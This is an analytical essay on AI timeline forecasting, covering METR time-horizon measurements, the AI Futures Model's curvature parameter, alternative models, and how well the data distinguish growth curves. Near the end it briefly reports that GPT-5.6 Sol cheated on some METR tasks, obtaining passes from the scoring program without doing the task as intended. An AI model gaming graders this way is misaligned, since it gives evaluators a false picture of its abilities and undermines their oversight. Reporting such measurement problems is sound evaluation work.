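METR researcher Thomas Kwa pointed out that changing d alone can move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2050. His February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, gives the later date as 2049. The note doesn't include the settings for either date, though Kwa later associated 2049 with a d of 1.

Other published results use different milestones and settings, so their dates can't be compared directly.

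| Milestone | Other settings | Change in d | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | not stated | not stated | 2028 to 2049 |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's | his own value to 1 | 2029 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | website defaults | 0.92 to 1 | July 2034 to after 2045 |
| Superintelligence | set by hand for a 2027 arrival | 0.85 to 1 | December 2027 to November 2034 |

Removing the curvature delays the date by five years in Kokotajlo's case and by more than 11 in the default case. Kokotajlo sets the horizon required for an Automated Coder much lower than Lifland does, so a change in d compounds over fewer doublings. He later changed the date for the exponential run from 2034 to 2035, and said that nobody should put much weight on the number because it depends on other subjective parameters.

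These delays are also longer than the simple arithmetic suggests, which is that raising d from 0.92 to 0.99 delays 18 doublings by 27 months. When one of the modellers made that change on the website, the Automated Coder arrived in January 2040, about nine years after the late-2030 median that Lifland's parameters gave. A user who set d to exactly 1 got 2042. The arithmetic assumes steady growth in effective compute, but in the model, computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years. A company that hasn't met the requirement before the slowdown makes the remaining progress more slowly, and with less help from AI.

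The modeller then looked for other ways to delay the Automated Coder to about 2040. Lengthening the current doubling time to 9.5 months was enough (Lifland's median estimate is 5.5 months), but raising the required horizon to the slider's maximum was not. An error of 0.07 in d can therefore matter as much as an error of four months in the current doubling time. METR's data can help distinguish a current doubling time of 5.5 months from one of 9.5 months, but they are much less useful for distinguishing a d of 0.92 from one of 0.99.

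Kwa had noticed that d also affected the wait between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, which was 2.7 years with a d of 0.90 but more than four years with a d of 1. This puzzled him, since the horizon is supposed to matter only up to the Automated Coder. The wait seems to depend mainly on how late the Automated Coder arrives, because computing power grows more slowly by then. In the same experiments, a d of 0.99 and a 9.5-month doubling time gave almost the same arrival date, and the wait was four years and two months in both cases. The modeller acknowledged that the slope of the automation curve may also play a part.

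### Why d and the required horizon belong together

All these tests change d and hold the required horizon fixed, which probably exaggerates d's effect. Kokotajlo doubted that he should keep his other parameters unchanged in the exponential run. He thought that someone who expects exponential growth has to mean something different by a long horizon, and might then require a different horizon length for an Automated Coder.

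He thinks the natural interpretation of an AI's horizon is that a company would do better to use the AI for coding tasks much shorter than the horizon and hire a person for tasks much longer than it. According to the argument from infinity, exponential growth in this horizon never produces an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length, unless the horizon jumps suddenly at some uncertain date.

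A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* made the related objection that the arguments for superexponential growth concern how the horizon responds to effective compute. They don't show that automating coding takes less effective compute than previously thought. If horizon doublings turn out to take less effective compute, perhaps AI will just have a longer horizon by the time it can automate coding.

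By the table's figures, with a d of 0.92, the 18 doublings from one hour to 130 years need as much effective compute as 9.7 doublings would if each needed as much as the first. With a d of 1, the same effective compute takes the horizon only to about 840 hours, or five working months. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when coding will be automated even if one expects an exponential and requires a horizon of five months, while the other expects a d of 0.92 and requires 130 years. If the first forecaster adopted the second's requirement but not the second's d, the forecast would move almost three years later for no good reason.

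Lifland argued that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace human coders, so the requirement should be a length of task. But Kwa thinks it's unclear what an AI with a 125-year horizon can do. He asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the same feedback from a manager, or whether it would need less feedback. He also thinks three years, let alone 125, is far more than an AI needs to automate so much coding that running experiments and choosing them well become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed with him about the 125 years.

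### The forecasts since December 2025

With Lifland's parameters, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's parameters gave a median of 2029. He kept that median in one version of the announcement and added a year for caution in the other. He admitted that he intuitively felt the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model.

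The project broke down the difference from its earlier forecast using the old milestone, the superhuman coder. With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth in both models, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from expecting AI to help less before coding is fully automated. Counting experiments as well as labour as an input to research added another year, and so did slower projected growth in computing power and staff. The last year came from new parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend.

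Of that last year, 0.6 years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. New measurements of the horizon therefore account for only about an eighth of the five-year shift, and changed assumptions account for most of the rest. The project says its views changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence. Removing the curvature from the old model would have delayed its date by only 20 months, to September 2028.

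In April 2026, the forecasts moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder became mid-2028, and Lifland's became mid-2030, two years earlier than his December forecast. The changes came from a shorter estimated doubling time, new data and a lower required horizon.

The simple formula gives a rough estimate of these effects. With a d of 0.92, cutting the first doubling from 5.5 months to four brings the 18th doubling forward by about 15 months. Cutting the required horizon to a tenth brings the date forward by less than four months, because the last doublings are short. With a d of 1, the same cut would bring it forward by 13 months. A forecaster who believes the doubling time is shrinking therefore has more reason to watch the current pace than to argue about the required horizon.

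The shorter doubling time drew on new data, but like the lower requirement, it also depended on judgment. In December, Lifland had chosen a doubling time longer than the recent trend because the speed-up might be temporary. Later models kept up the faster pace, which made that caution harder to justify, but he still had to judge how many months of fast progress were enough to change his estimate. Kokotajlo had said in advance that he expected a slowdown within a year or two, and that he would shorten his forecast if horizons kept growing at the current pace or accelerated.

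Horizons that grow faster than expected can bring the forecast forward without a change in d, even if the new points lie on a straight line.

### A forecast without horizons

Kwa wanted to know how much of the forecast would survive without the horizon. His own model, described in the February note, has eight parameters, none of which is a horizon, and he built it in about 15 hours. It directly tracks the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, f. In simplified form:

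dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C · S) − log E₅₀))

S is the efficiency of the company's software, C is its computing power and L is its human labour. C times S is effective compute, and E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the work. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and v sets how fast automation spreads as effective compute grows. σ is the same S-curve that METR uses to estimate horizons.

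People work only on the share that AI can't do, 1 − f. If AI automates half the work, their labour goes twice as far, and if it automates 99%, it goes 100 times as far. Putting the S-curve into that relationship gives

1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (C · S / E₅₀)^v

When effective compute grows exponentially, the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1 does too. In effect, Kwa draws a straight line on a logarithmic scale for the help people get from AI instead of for the horizon.

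The middle of his ranges shows how the date is calculated. Software efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At the middle value of v, the part of the multiplier above 1 grows about 2.5-fold a year. If AI could automate 37.5% of the work in January 2026, the multiplier was 1.6. For the multiplier to reach 100, the part above 1 must grow from 0.6 to 99, or 165-fold. At a constant pace, this takes five years and eight months, until autumn 2031.

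Kwa's simulations add slower growth in computing power after 2029, diminishing returns, and the effect of automation on research itself. Their median date for 99% automation is in 2032, given as "late 2032" in the note's summary and "mid-2032" further down. The date moves past 2036 only if automation spreads slowly and software improvements quickly become harder to find, both together.

He chose several assumptions to make progress slower. He assumed that AI never automates all the work, that no amount of progress on one task makes up for being stuck on another, and that AI gives no separate boost by choosing experiments better than people do. One other assumption makes progress faster, because it lets computing power substitute for labour more easily than in the AI Futures Model, where unlimited computing power with a fixed staff would not produce unlimited progress.

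A forecast for the early 2030s therefore doesn't need a superexponential horizon. Even in Kokotajlo's model, an exponential horizon that doubles every four months gives an Automated Coder in 2030, only one year later than his superexponential version. Superexponential growth matters much more for the earliest dates. Removing it from the settings chosen for a 2027 arrival delays superintelligence by almost seven years, even though all the other settings favour fast progress. It also matters if a forecaster combines Lifland's long required horizon with a slower current pace, because an exponential horizon then puts the Automated Coder in the 2040s.

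The agreement around 2032 is weaker support than it looks, because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and took his parameter ranges from other forecasts and from asking around. His milestone also covers nearly all AI research and development, while an Automated Coder does all of the coding but no other part of that work. He says he doesn't put much weight on the exact date. He wanted to test the model against earlier years but couldn't, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

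Lifland thought the simple model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall forecast was more uncertain than the model's. They disagreed more seriously about whether measurements of AI's help with research can replace d. Kwa argued that even rough guesses at how much AI helps are evidence against the latest dates. If AI could automate at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, he argued, automation is spreading too fast for a forecast of 2049. Lifland answered that there was very little evidence about how much AI helps now, and even less about the curve that help will follow. Both agreed that by the end of 2026, direct measurements of AI's help could plausibly be a better basis for forecasts than the task horizon.

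## The case that the data cannot choose between curves

The most general objection titotal raised to the 2025 forecast is that many curves fit METR's past horizons about equally well but reach the same milestone years apart. The forecaster's choice of curve therefore largely determines the predicted date. Fixing every bug in the forecast would not have answered this objection.

### Two curves with the same past

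titotal fitted two curves to the 11 horizons then on METR's chart, at 80% reliability. Both are superexponential and have three adjustable numbers. The first follows the *AI 2027* rule, but with the numbers chosen to fit the data. It starts at a horizon of 9.5 minutes, its first doubling takes 0.3855 years (4.6 months), and each later doubling takes 8.38% less time than the one before. With t in years from spring 2025, that gives

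H(t) = 9.5 minutes · (1 − 0.217t)^(−7.92)

The second curve, which titotal called "quadexp", adds a squared term to an ordinary exponential:

H(t) = 9.5 minutes · 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

Here the number of doublings per year rises by 0.2 every year, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the horizon stays finite on every date. The table compares the two curves, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000 hours.

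| Years from spring 2025 | Shrinking-doubling curve | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.7 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| −3 | 11 seconds | 12 seconds |
| −1 | 2.0 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 4 working months | 27 hours |
| 4 | 800 working years | 1.2 working months |
| 5 | infinite since late 2029 | 10 working months |

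Over the five years before spring 2025, the curves differ by at most about 15%. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), the error bars on a single horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

Results from nearly a year of new models didn't show which curve was better. By February 2026, the first curve had reached 48 minutes and quadexp had reached 36, but METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 higher than both, at just over an hour. A supporter of either curve could refit it with a higher starting point or a shorter first doubling time, and the two new curves would again agree on the past data.

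### Six forecasts from one chart

titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that explains why some of the data should count and some shouldn't. The dates are for Jurkovic's and Lifland's 2025 requirements for a superhuman coder, 80% horizons of 250 hours and ten working years.

| Curve | What its supporter assumes | 250 hours | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest models were too weak to count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
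| *AI 2027* | Jurkovic's settings, including AI's help with research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | The fast pace of 2024 and 2025 continues unchanged | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Progress speeds up slowly and steadily | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's line | The long-run pace continues unchanged | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | An S-curve levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of the six. Most of them give dates within ten years, but only because they share the assumptions that current trends will continue, that a superhuman coder is possible soon, and that METR's horizons are a reasonable measure of progress. titotal doesn't accept all of these. Progress could also stall, restart and stall again, which no smooth curve would capture.

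The fastest curves have since been ruled out. Mid-2026 has passed, and in April even Kokotajlo expected the related Automated Coder milestone only in mid-2028. "New normal" also looks unlikely. To get from just over an hour in February 2026 to 250 hours by mid-2027, the 80% horizon would have to double about every two months. Quadexp requires a doubling about every five months to meet its first date, and METR's line requires one about every eight. "Last gasp" is still possible, because its ceiling applies to 80% horizons and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is a 50% horizon.

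New data can therefore eliminate extreme curves, but the ones that remain still range from the late 2020s to never.

### Four curves through the individual results

Eleven horizons are only a summary of METR's data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted on LessWrong in February 2026, analyzed the individual task results instead. It included models up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

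It uses an item-response model, a method from educational testing. If two students take exams with different questions, their percentage scores aren't comparable, because one exam may have been harder. An item-response model estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

p = σ(a · (θ − b))

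The AI's ability is θ, the task's difficulty is b, and σ is the S-curve METR uses. The discrimination a measures how sharply a task separates strong AIs from weak ones. A very easy task has low discrimination because every AI gets it right.

The reanalysis assumes that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but it lets each task be easier or harder than others of its length. These deviations are large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

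The last step is to choose a curve for how ability changes with release date. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. The author tried that line and three other curves: a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can bend either way; and an S-curve, which levels off. The table gives the mean dates for 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
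|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic each give a mean date for the 125-year horizon that lies outside the other's interval. A forecaster who used only one of these curves would report too narrow an interval, because it would leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of curve.

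The dates appear to count a month as about 730 clock hours. On the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, so a horizon of 730 hours in September 2028 implies one of 3.6 hours in December 2025, which is close to METR's estimates for the best models of that time. A horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, in September 2028 would imply only 49 minutes. If the table counted working hours instead, the straight line would reach a month about nine months earlier than the table shows.

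The author compared the curves using ELPD-LOO, a standard estimate of how well a model predicts results it wasn't fitted to. The four scores differed by at most about six points, and the author considers the fits equally good. This may not be a hard test, though. Such scores usually come from leaving out one result at a time, and an AI's other results already reveal its ability, whatever the shape of the trend. Leaving out all the newest AIs and using each curve to predict their results would be closer to what forecasters do.

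### Why the singularity date didn't move

The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, the singularity date. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst first assigns a probability to each possible value, called the prior, and then uses the data to adjust those probabilities. The probabilities for the singularity date hardly changed, so the data contained almost no information about it.

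Suppose the horizon now doubles every four months, and the doubling time is shrinking steadily to zero. If it reaches zero in five years, it must have been 5.6 months two years ago. If it takes ten years, it was 4.8 months. The horizon would have doubled 5.0 times over those two years in the first case and 5.5 times in the second. The horizon two years ago therefore differs by only about a third between the two cases, and METR's error bars are wider than that. An analyst who starts out expecting a singularity in a particular year, whether 2030 or 2045, will get the same year back from the data.

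The power law can accelerate or slow down, depending on whether its exponent is above or below 1, and the fit favoured acceleration. The author concluded that, on that model, the data don't support subexponential growth.

But the S-curve, which also slows down, fitted about as well. The upward lean could also come from a single change of pace around 2024, followed by a straight line. Tomas Korenblit, a data-science undergraduate, tested this in a follow-up. His best-fitting line bends in early 2024 and is more than seven times as steep afterwards. He then combined the bent line with a straight one, choosing the weights that best predicted unseen results, and the bent line received 64%. He called this "a lean, not a clear win", because the two fitted almost equally well.

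### What METR's researchers answered

Kwa pointed out that the reanalysis had left out METR's data from before the newer task suite, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best, and the other curves to fit the early years badly. The author then added the older models. The four scores moved closer together, to within about three points of each other, so the straight line didn't fit the longer record clearly better than the other curves. The longer record also showed a kink around 2024 that no single smooth curve fitted well. The author still prefers the newer data alone for forecasting.

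The long record is better evidence for fast growth than for any particular curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post about how few tasks determine recent horizons, argued that exponential progress is hard to dispute because six years of data and similar trends in other datasets support it. *BRIDGE* (2026), for example, applied an item-response model to several benchmarks and found a doubling time of about six months. But *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measurements are too noisy to show the trend over periods shorter than several years. That noise would also make a shrinking doubling time hard to detect, because detecting it requires comparing one short period with the next.

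Tom Cunningham, a colleague cited in METR's note, points out that a consistent error in METR's estimates for the longer, untimed tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025.

METR's researchers disagreed more directly with the post's second claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. The author distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a randomly chosen task. Random tasks include some very hard ones, which lower the success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and five minutes on random ones, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

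Kwa replied that METR's curve already includes hard and easy tasks of each length, so it comes closer to the random-task definition than the author thought. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed that horizons should be based on random tasks. But his own Bayesian model gave recent leading AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's estimates. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated rough estimates of task length as measurements, which would make difficulty look more variable than it is. This could plausibly explain a horizon as short as five minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says Bayesian models are relatively unlikely to move horizons outside METR's existing confidence intervals.

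This dispute has surprisingly little effect on the forecast dates. Switching from average to random tasks delays the 125-year horizon at 80% reliability by 20 months on the straight line, from December 2032 to August 2034, and by ten months on the quadratic, from February to December 2030. Choosing the straight line over the quadratic delays it by 34 months on average tasks and by 44 on random ones. Being wrong about the current horizon by a factor of ten or more therefore shifts the forecast date less than choosing the wrong curve.

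### What an extra parameter costs

A curve with more adjustable parameters can fit a short series more closely. A polynomial with 11 parameters fits 11 points exactly, including any errors in them, and those errors grow when the curve is extended into the future.

Suppose 11 AI models come out at equal intervals over six years, and each measured horizon has an independent random error of about half a doubling. Let t be the number of intervals from the middle model, so that the last model is at t = 5. The standard error of the fitted trend, in doublings, is

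straight line: 0.5 · √(1/11 + t²/110)

quadratic: 0.5 · √(1/11 + t²/110 + (t² − 10)²/858)

At the last model, the errors are similar, 0.28 doublings for the line and 0.38 for the quadratic. Five years later, they are 0.65 and 2.9. The line's forecast is then uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in each direction, and the quadratic's by a factor of almost eight. The quadratic's error grows faster because the final term in the formula for its error grows with the fourth power of t.

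But the formula leaves out the risk that a straight line is the wrong shape. If the true trend is quadexp, a line fitted to those six years will be about six doublings too low five years later. The line gives the better forecast only if the true bend is less than about half as strong as quadexp's. In that range, a fitted curve is the right type, but its bend comes mostly from noise, which causes more error than leaving the bend out.

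titotal sided with Kwa and colleagues, who had refused to fit anything more complicated than an exponential. By titotal's count, the first method of the *AI 2027* forecast has nine parameters, and the second adds about five more. This isn't quite overfitting, because the forecasters set most of the values by judgment instead of fitting them. But 11 points can't check that many judgments either. The *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that a simpler model would still need intuitive adjustments for the factors it left out, and that it's more transparent to put numbers on them. This is a fair defence of writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them any better supported.

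### Why a ceiling stays hidden

An S-curve has a different problem. If K is the ceiling, m the date when the horizon reaches half the ceiling, and D the early doubling time, then

H(t) = K / (1 + 2^((m − t)/D))

Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost exactly

K · 2^((t − m)/D)

Doubling K and moving m later by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged, so early data can show the growth rate but not the ceiling. With a four-month doubling time, for example, a ceiling of 100 hours and a midpoint in January 2028 give nearly the same early data as a ceiling of 200 hours and a midpoint in May.

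The curve falls to half the matching exponential only at m, when the horizon has reached half its ceiling. If measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, a forecaster could easily miss the slowdown until then. For this reason, titotal called the ten-hour ceiling of "last gasp" arbitrary. Ge and colleagues estimated a ceiling from the data, and Opus 4.6 exceeded it within months.

The S-curve in the Bayesian reanalysis deserves similar caution. It almost never reaches a one-month horizon, but three curves that keep rising fit the same results just as well, so its low forecast depends a good deal on its shape and priors. AI coding assistants chose the priors, and the author didn't test how much other priors would change the results.

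### The forecasters' reply

Lifland and his colleagues don't dispute that many curves fit the data. In the *Response*, they write that titotal's section on this could have appeared on their own blog. They base their case on the arguments about infinite horizons and long-horizon skills, not on the recent speed-up, and add that the data aren't strong evidence against a shrinking doubling time either.

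They also say that a curve should reach infinity at a finite level of effective compute, match their intuitions about the difficulty of long tasks, roughly fit the past, and be consistent with other trends such as AI companies' revenue. Quadexp fits the past but never reaches infinity, so they would reject it on conceptual grounds, which is legitimate when several curves fit the data. But even if horizons must eventually become infinite, they could follow quadexp through 2030 and bend upward more sharply later.

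titotal raised a conceptual objection to the curve they did choose. With the 2025 forecast's central values, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. titotal asked what could make an AI so much more reliable in so short a time. Computing power, data and staff would barely change in five weeks, breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule, and the forecast counts AI's own help with research separately. Even an AI working 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years for a single thousand-year task.

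The same values take the horizon from 12.5 years to 125, Lifland's later requirement for an Automated Coder, in about ten weeks. The objection therefore applies even if the curve only has to hold up to the required horizon, which is far below 10,000 years. Anyone who makes the argument about skills would have to explain progress that fast.

### Assigning probabilities anyway

A reader who can't choose one curve can divide the probability among several. The table does this with the reanalysis's dates for 50% horizons, using a normal distribution for each date's interval. The quadratic and the power law share the weight on accelerating curves equally, the straight line gets the rest, and the S-curve gets none.

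| Weight on accelerating curves | One-month horizon by the end of 2028 | 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 16% |
| 50% | 91% | 39% |
| 80% | 96% | 63% |

The choice of curve makes little difference for the one-month horizon but changes the answer fourfold for the 125-year horizon. Also giving the S-curve a 20% chance would multiply all these figures by 0.8.

The probabilities are less certain than they look. The reanalysis treats human task times as exact, so its intervals are too narrow. Even informed forecasts can go out of date quickly, as the January forecast in Planned Obsolescence did within weeks.

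When a forecast mixes curves, its median can also move earlier just because the forecaster has become less certain, as a reader of titotal's critique noticed. Suppose a forecaster gives superexponential growth 45% and exponential growth 45%, and nearly all the superexponential dates come first. The overall median then falls at about the 11th percentile of the exponential dates. If the forecaster becomes less certain about the doubling time and widens its range, the earliest exponential dates move earlier, and so does the median. Readers are less likely to misread this shift if the forecast reports the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year separately for each curve.

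Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give accelerating curves mainly on grounds outside METR's data. Someone persuaded by the argument about long-horizon skills might choose 80%, and someone who expects growth in computing power to slow might choose 20%. Lifland's 90% for superexponential growth shouldn't go into this table unchanged, because it isn't a probability about calendar time.

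## Whether the measured doubling time has shrunk

Horizons have grown faster in recent years than before 2023. METR published the doubling times below in January 2026. Each comes from a straight line fitted to the leading models released since a given starting year. The brackets give 95% intervals where METR calculated them.

| Models released since | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
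| 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days |
| 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

Fitting the trend from 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by 44% on the original suite and by 55% on the enlarged one. Switching to the enlarged suite also shortens the doubling time, by about a fifth for models since 2023, mainly because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the 196.5-day doubling time combines old horizons for those three models with new ones for the rest.

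Most later estimates are about four months. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives "roughly every four months", and the AI Futures Project used four to four and a half months in its April update. Four months is about 122 days, so these estimates are shorter than the long-run trend but longer than METR's January figure for models since 2024.

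METR's own fit barely changed when newer models were added. A chart page by Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Even without further acceleration, five more months at January's fast pace of 89 days per doubling should have cut the since-2023 figure from 131 to roughly 123 days. METR's March correction, which lowered the newest horizons, probably explains much of the difference. Either way, the fit shows no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking in early 2026.

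### Why a later starting year can't show the shape

All three of METR's January trend lines end on the same date, so they all include the fast growth of 2024 and 2025. A line that starts later includes less of the slow growth before 2024, so its doubling time will be shorter whether the pace rose gradually or changed only once.

The table compares two invented histories. In one, the doubling time drops from eight months to four in January 2024 and stays there. In the other, it shrinks a little every year.

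| | One change in 2024 | Gradual shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings in 2019 to 2022 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Doublings in 2023 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Doublings in 2024 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Doublings in 2025 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Average doubling time since 2019 | 6.2 months | 6.2 months |
| Average doubling time since 2023 | 4.8 months | 4.4 months |
| Average doubling time since 2024 | 4.0 months | 3.9 months |

The averages fall in both columns, and the columns never differ by more than 0.4 months. METR's interval for models since 2023 runs from 3.5 to 5.3 months, so it is consistent with both histories. The two histories differ clearly only when individual years are compared. After a single change, the doubling time is the same in 2024 and 2025, but under gradual shrinkage it falls from 4.6 months to 3.4.

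In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which looks like gradual shrinkage. But Kwa and colleagues had estimated about three months from the 2024 models alone, and if they were right, Greenblatt's 2025 figure would mean that growth slowed that year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR based its early estimate of a faster pace on only six data points, and a single year contains too few leading models to show whether growth sped up.

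Greenblatt had also thought there were reasonable arguments for much faster progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table lists METR's 50% horizons for leading models. The second figure for o1 and the figure for GPT-5.2 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The other figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from January 2026 or earlier.

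| Model | Release | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
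| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | none | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | none | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | none | at least 16 hours |

Comparing GPT-5's figure in the third column with Opus 4.6's in the fourth overstates the acceleration METR measured. METR has also published several different estimates for the same model, including 92, 94, 110 and 121 minutes for o3.

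The March 2026 correction changed the series again. METR's program for fitting S-curves had penalised steep slopes, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. According to METR, this raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which exaggerated growth. Fixing the mistake cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If it affected only the newest model, it would lengthen January's doubling time from 89 days to about 92, so the mistake can't account for the faster pace since 2024.

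Other reasonable choices affect the last part of the series more. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks, and also estimated what it would be if the human task times contained no errors. The last column below assumes that GPT-5 stays at 214 minutes, because METR found that these choices generally affect earlier models much less.

| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
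|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 hours 59 minutes | 3.4 months |
| Adjusted for errors in task times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 5.5 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 5.9 months |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes | 10 months |

In the half-year after GPT-5, time horizons grew much faster than METR's long-run trend under the standard calculation, but more slowly than the trend under the strictest one. METR doesn't recommend the strictest figure, and it warns against relying on the adjustment for errors, which extrapolates from the effect of adding more noise. But the table shows that a doubling time measured over six months is weak evidence.

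Almost all the effect of removing the public tasks comes from the RE-Bench problems. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6, and on three others it rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. It suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimisation problems. Even so, a handful of tasks accounts for nearly five hours of the model's 12-hour time horizon.

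### Too few tasks at the top

METR can measure a horizon well only if its suite has enough tasks that the model fails. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. Lee notes that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its ability. METR's interval for the model runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR stressing how noisy the estimate is.

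At this end of the suite, a small improvement in the score becomes a large improvement in the horizon. Solving METR's formula for h gives

h = t · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the success rate on tasks of length t. The table applies this to 16-hour tasks. A slope β of 0.86 is typical of the 2025 models, and 0.6 is close to that of Opus 4.6.

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Horizon if β is 0.86 | Horizon if β is 0.6 |
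|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 hours | 8 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 60% | 26 hours | 31 hours |
| 70% | 43 hours | 66 hours |
| 80% | 80 hours | 161 hours |

With the shallower slope, raising the success rate from 50% to 60% nearly doubles the horizon, which is about four months of progress at the recent pace. If only five tasks determined a model's success rate, passing one more would raise it by 20 points. METR fits its curve to the whole suite, which reduces the effect of any one task, but the long tasks still strongly influence the newest models' horizons.

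METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Since the estimate is only a lower bound, the growth from Opus 4.6 to Mythos could be less than half a doubling or several doublings. METR had added no newer model by early September.

METR published an analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but without a figure it considered robust. The horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it got a pass from the scoring program without doing the task as intended. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a year and a half of progress, so the measurement is too uncertain to test any choice of curve.

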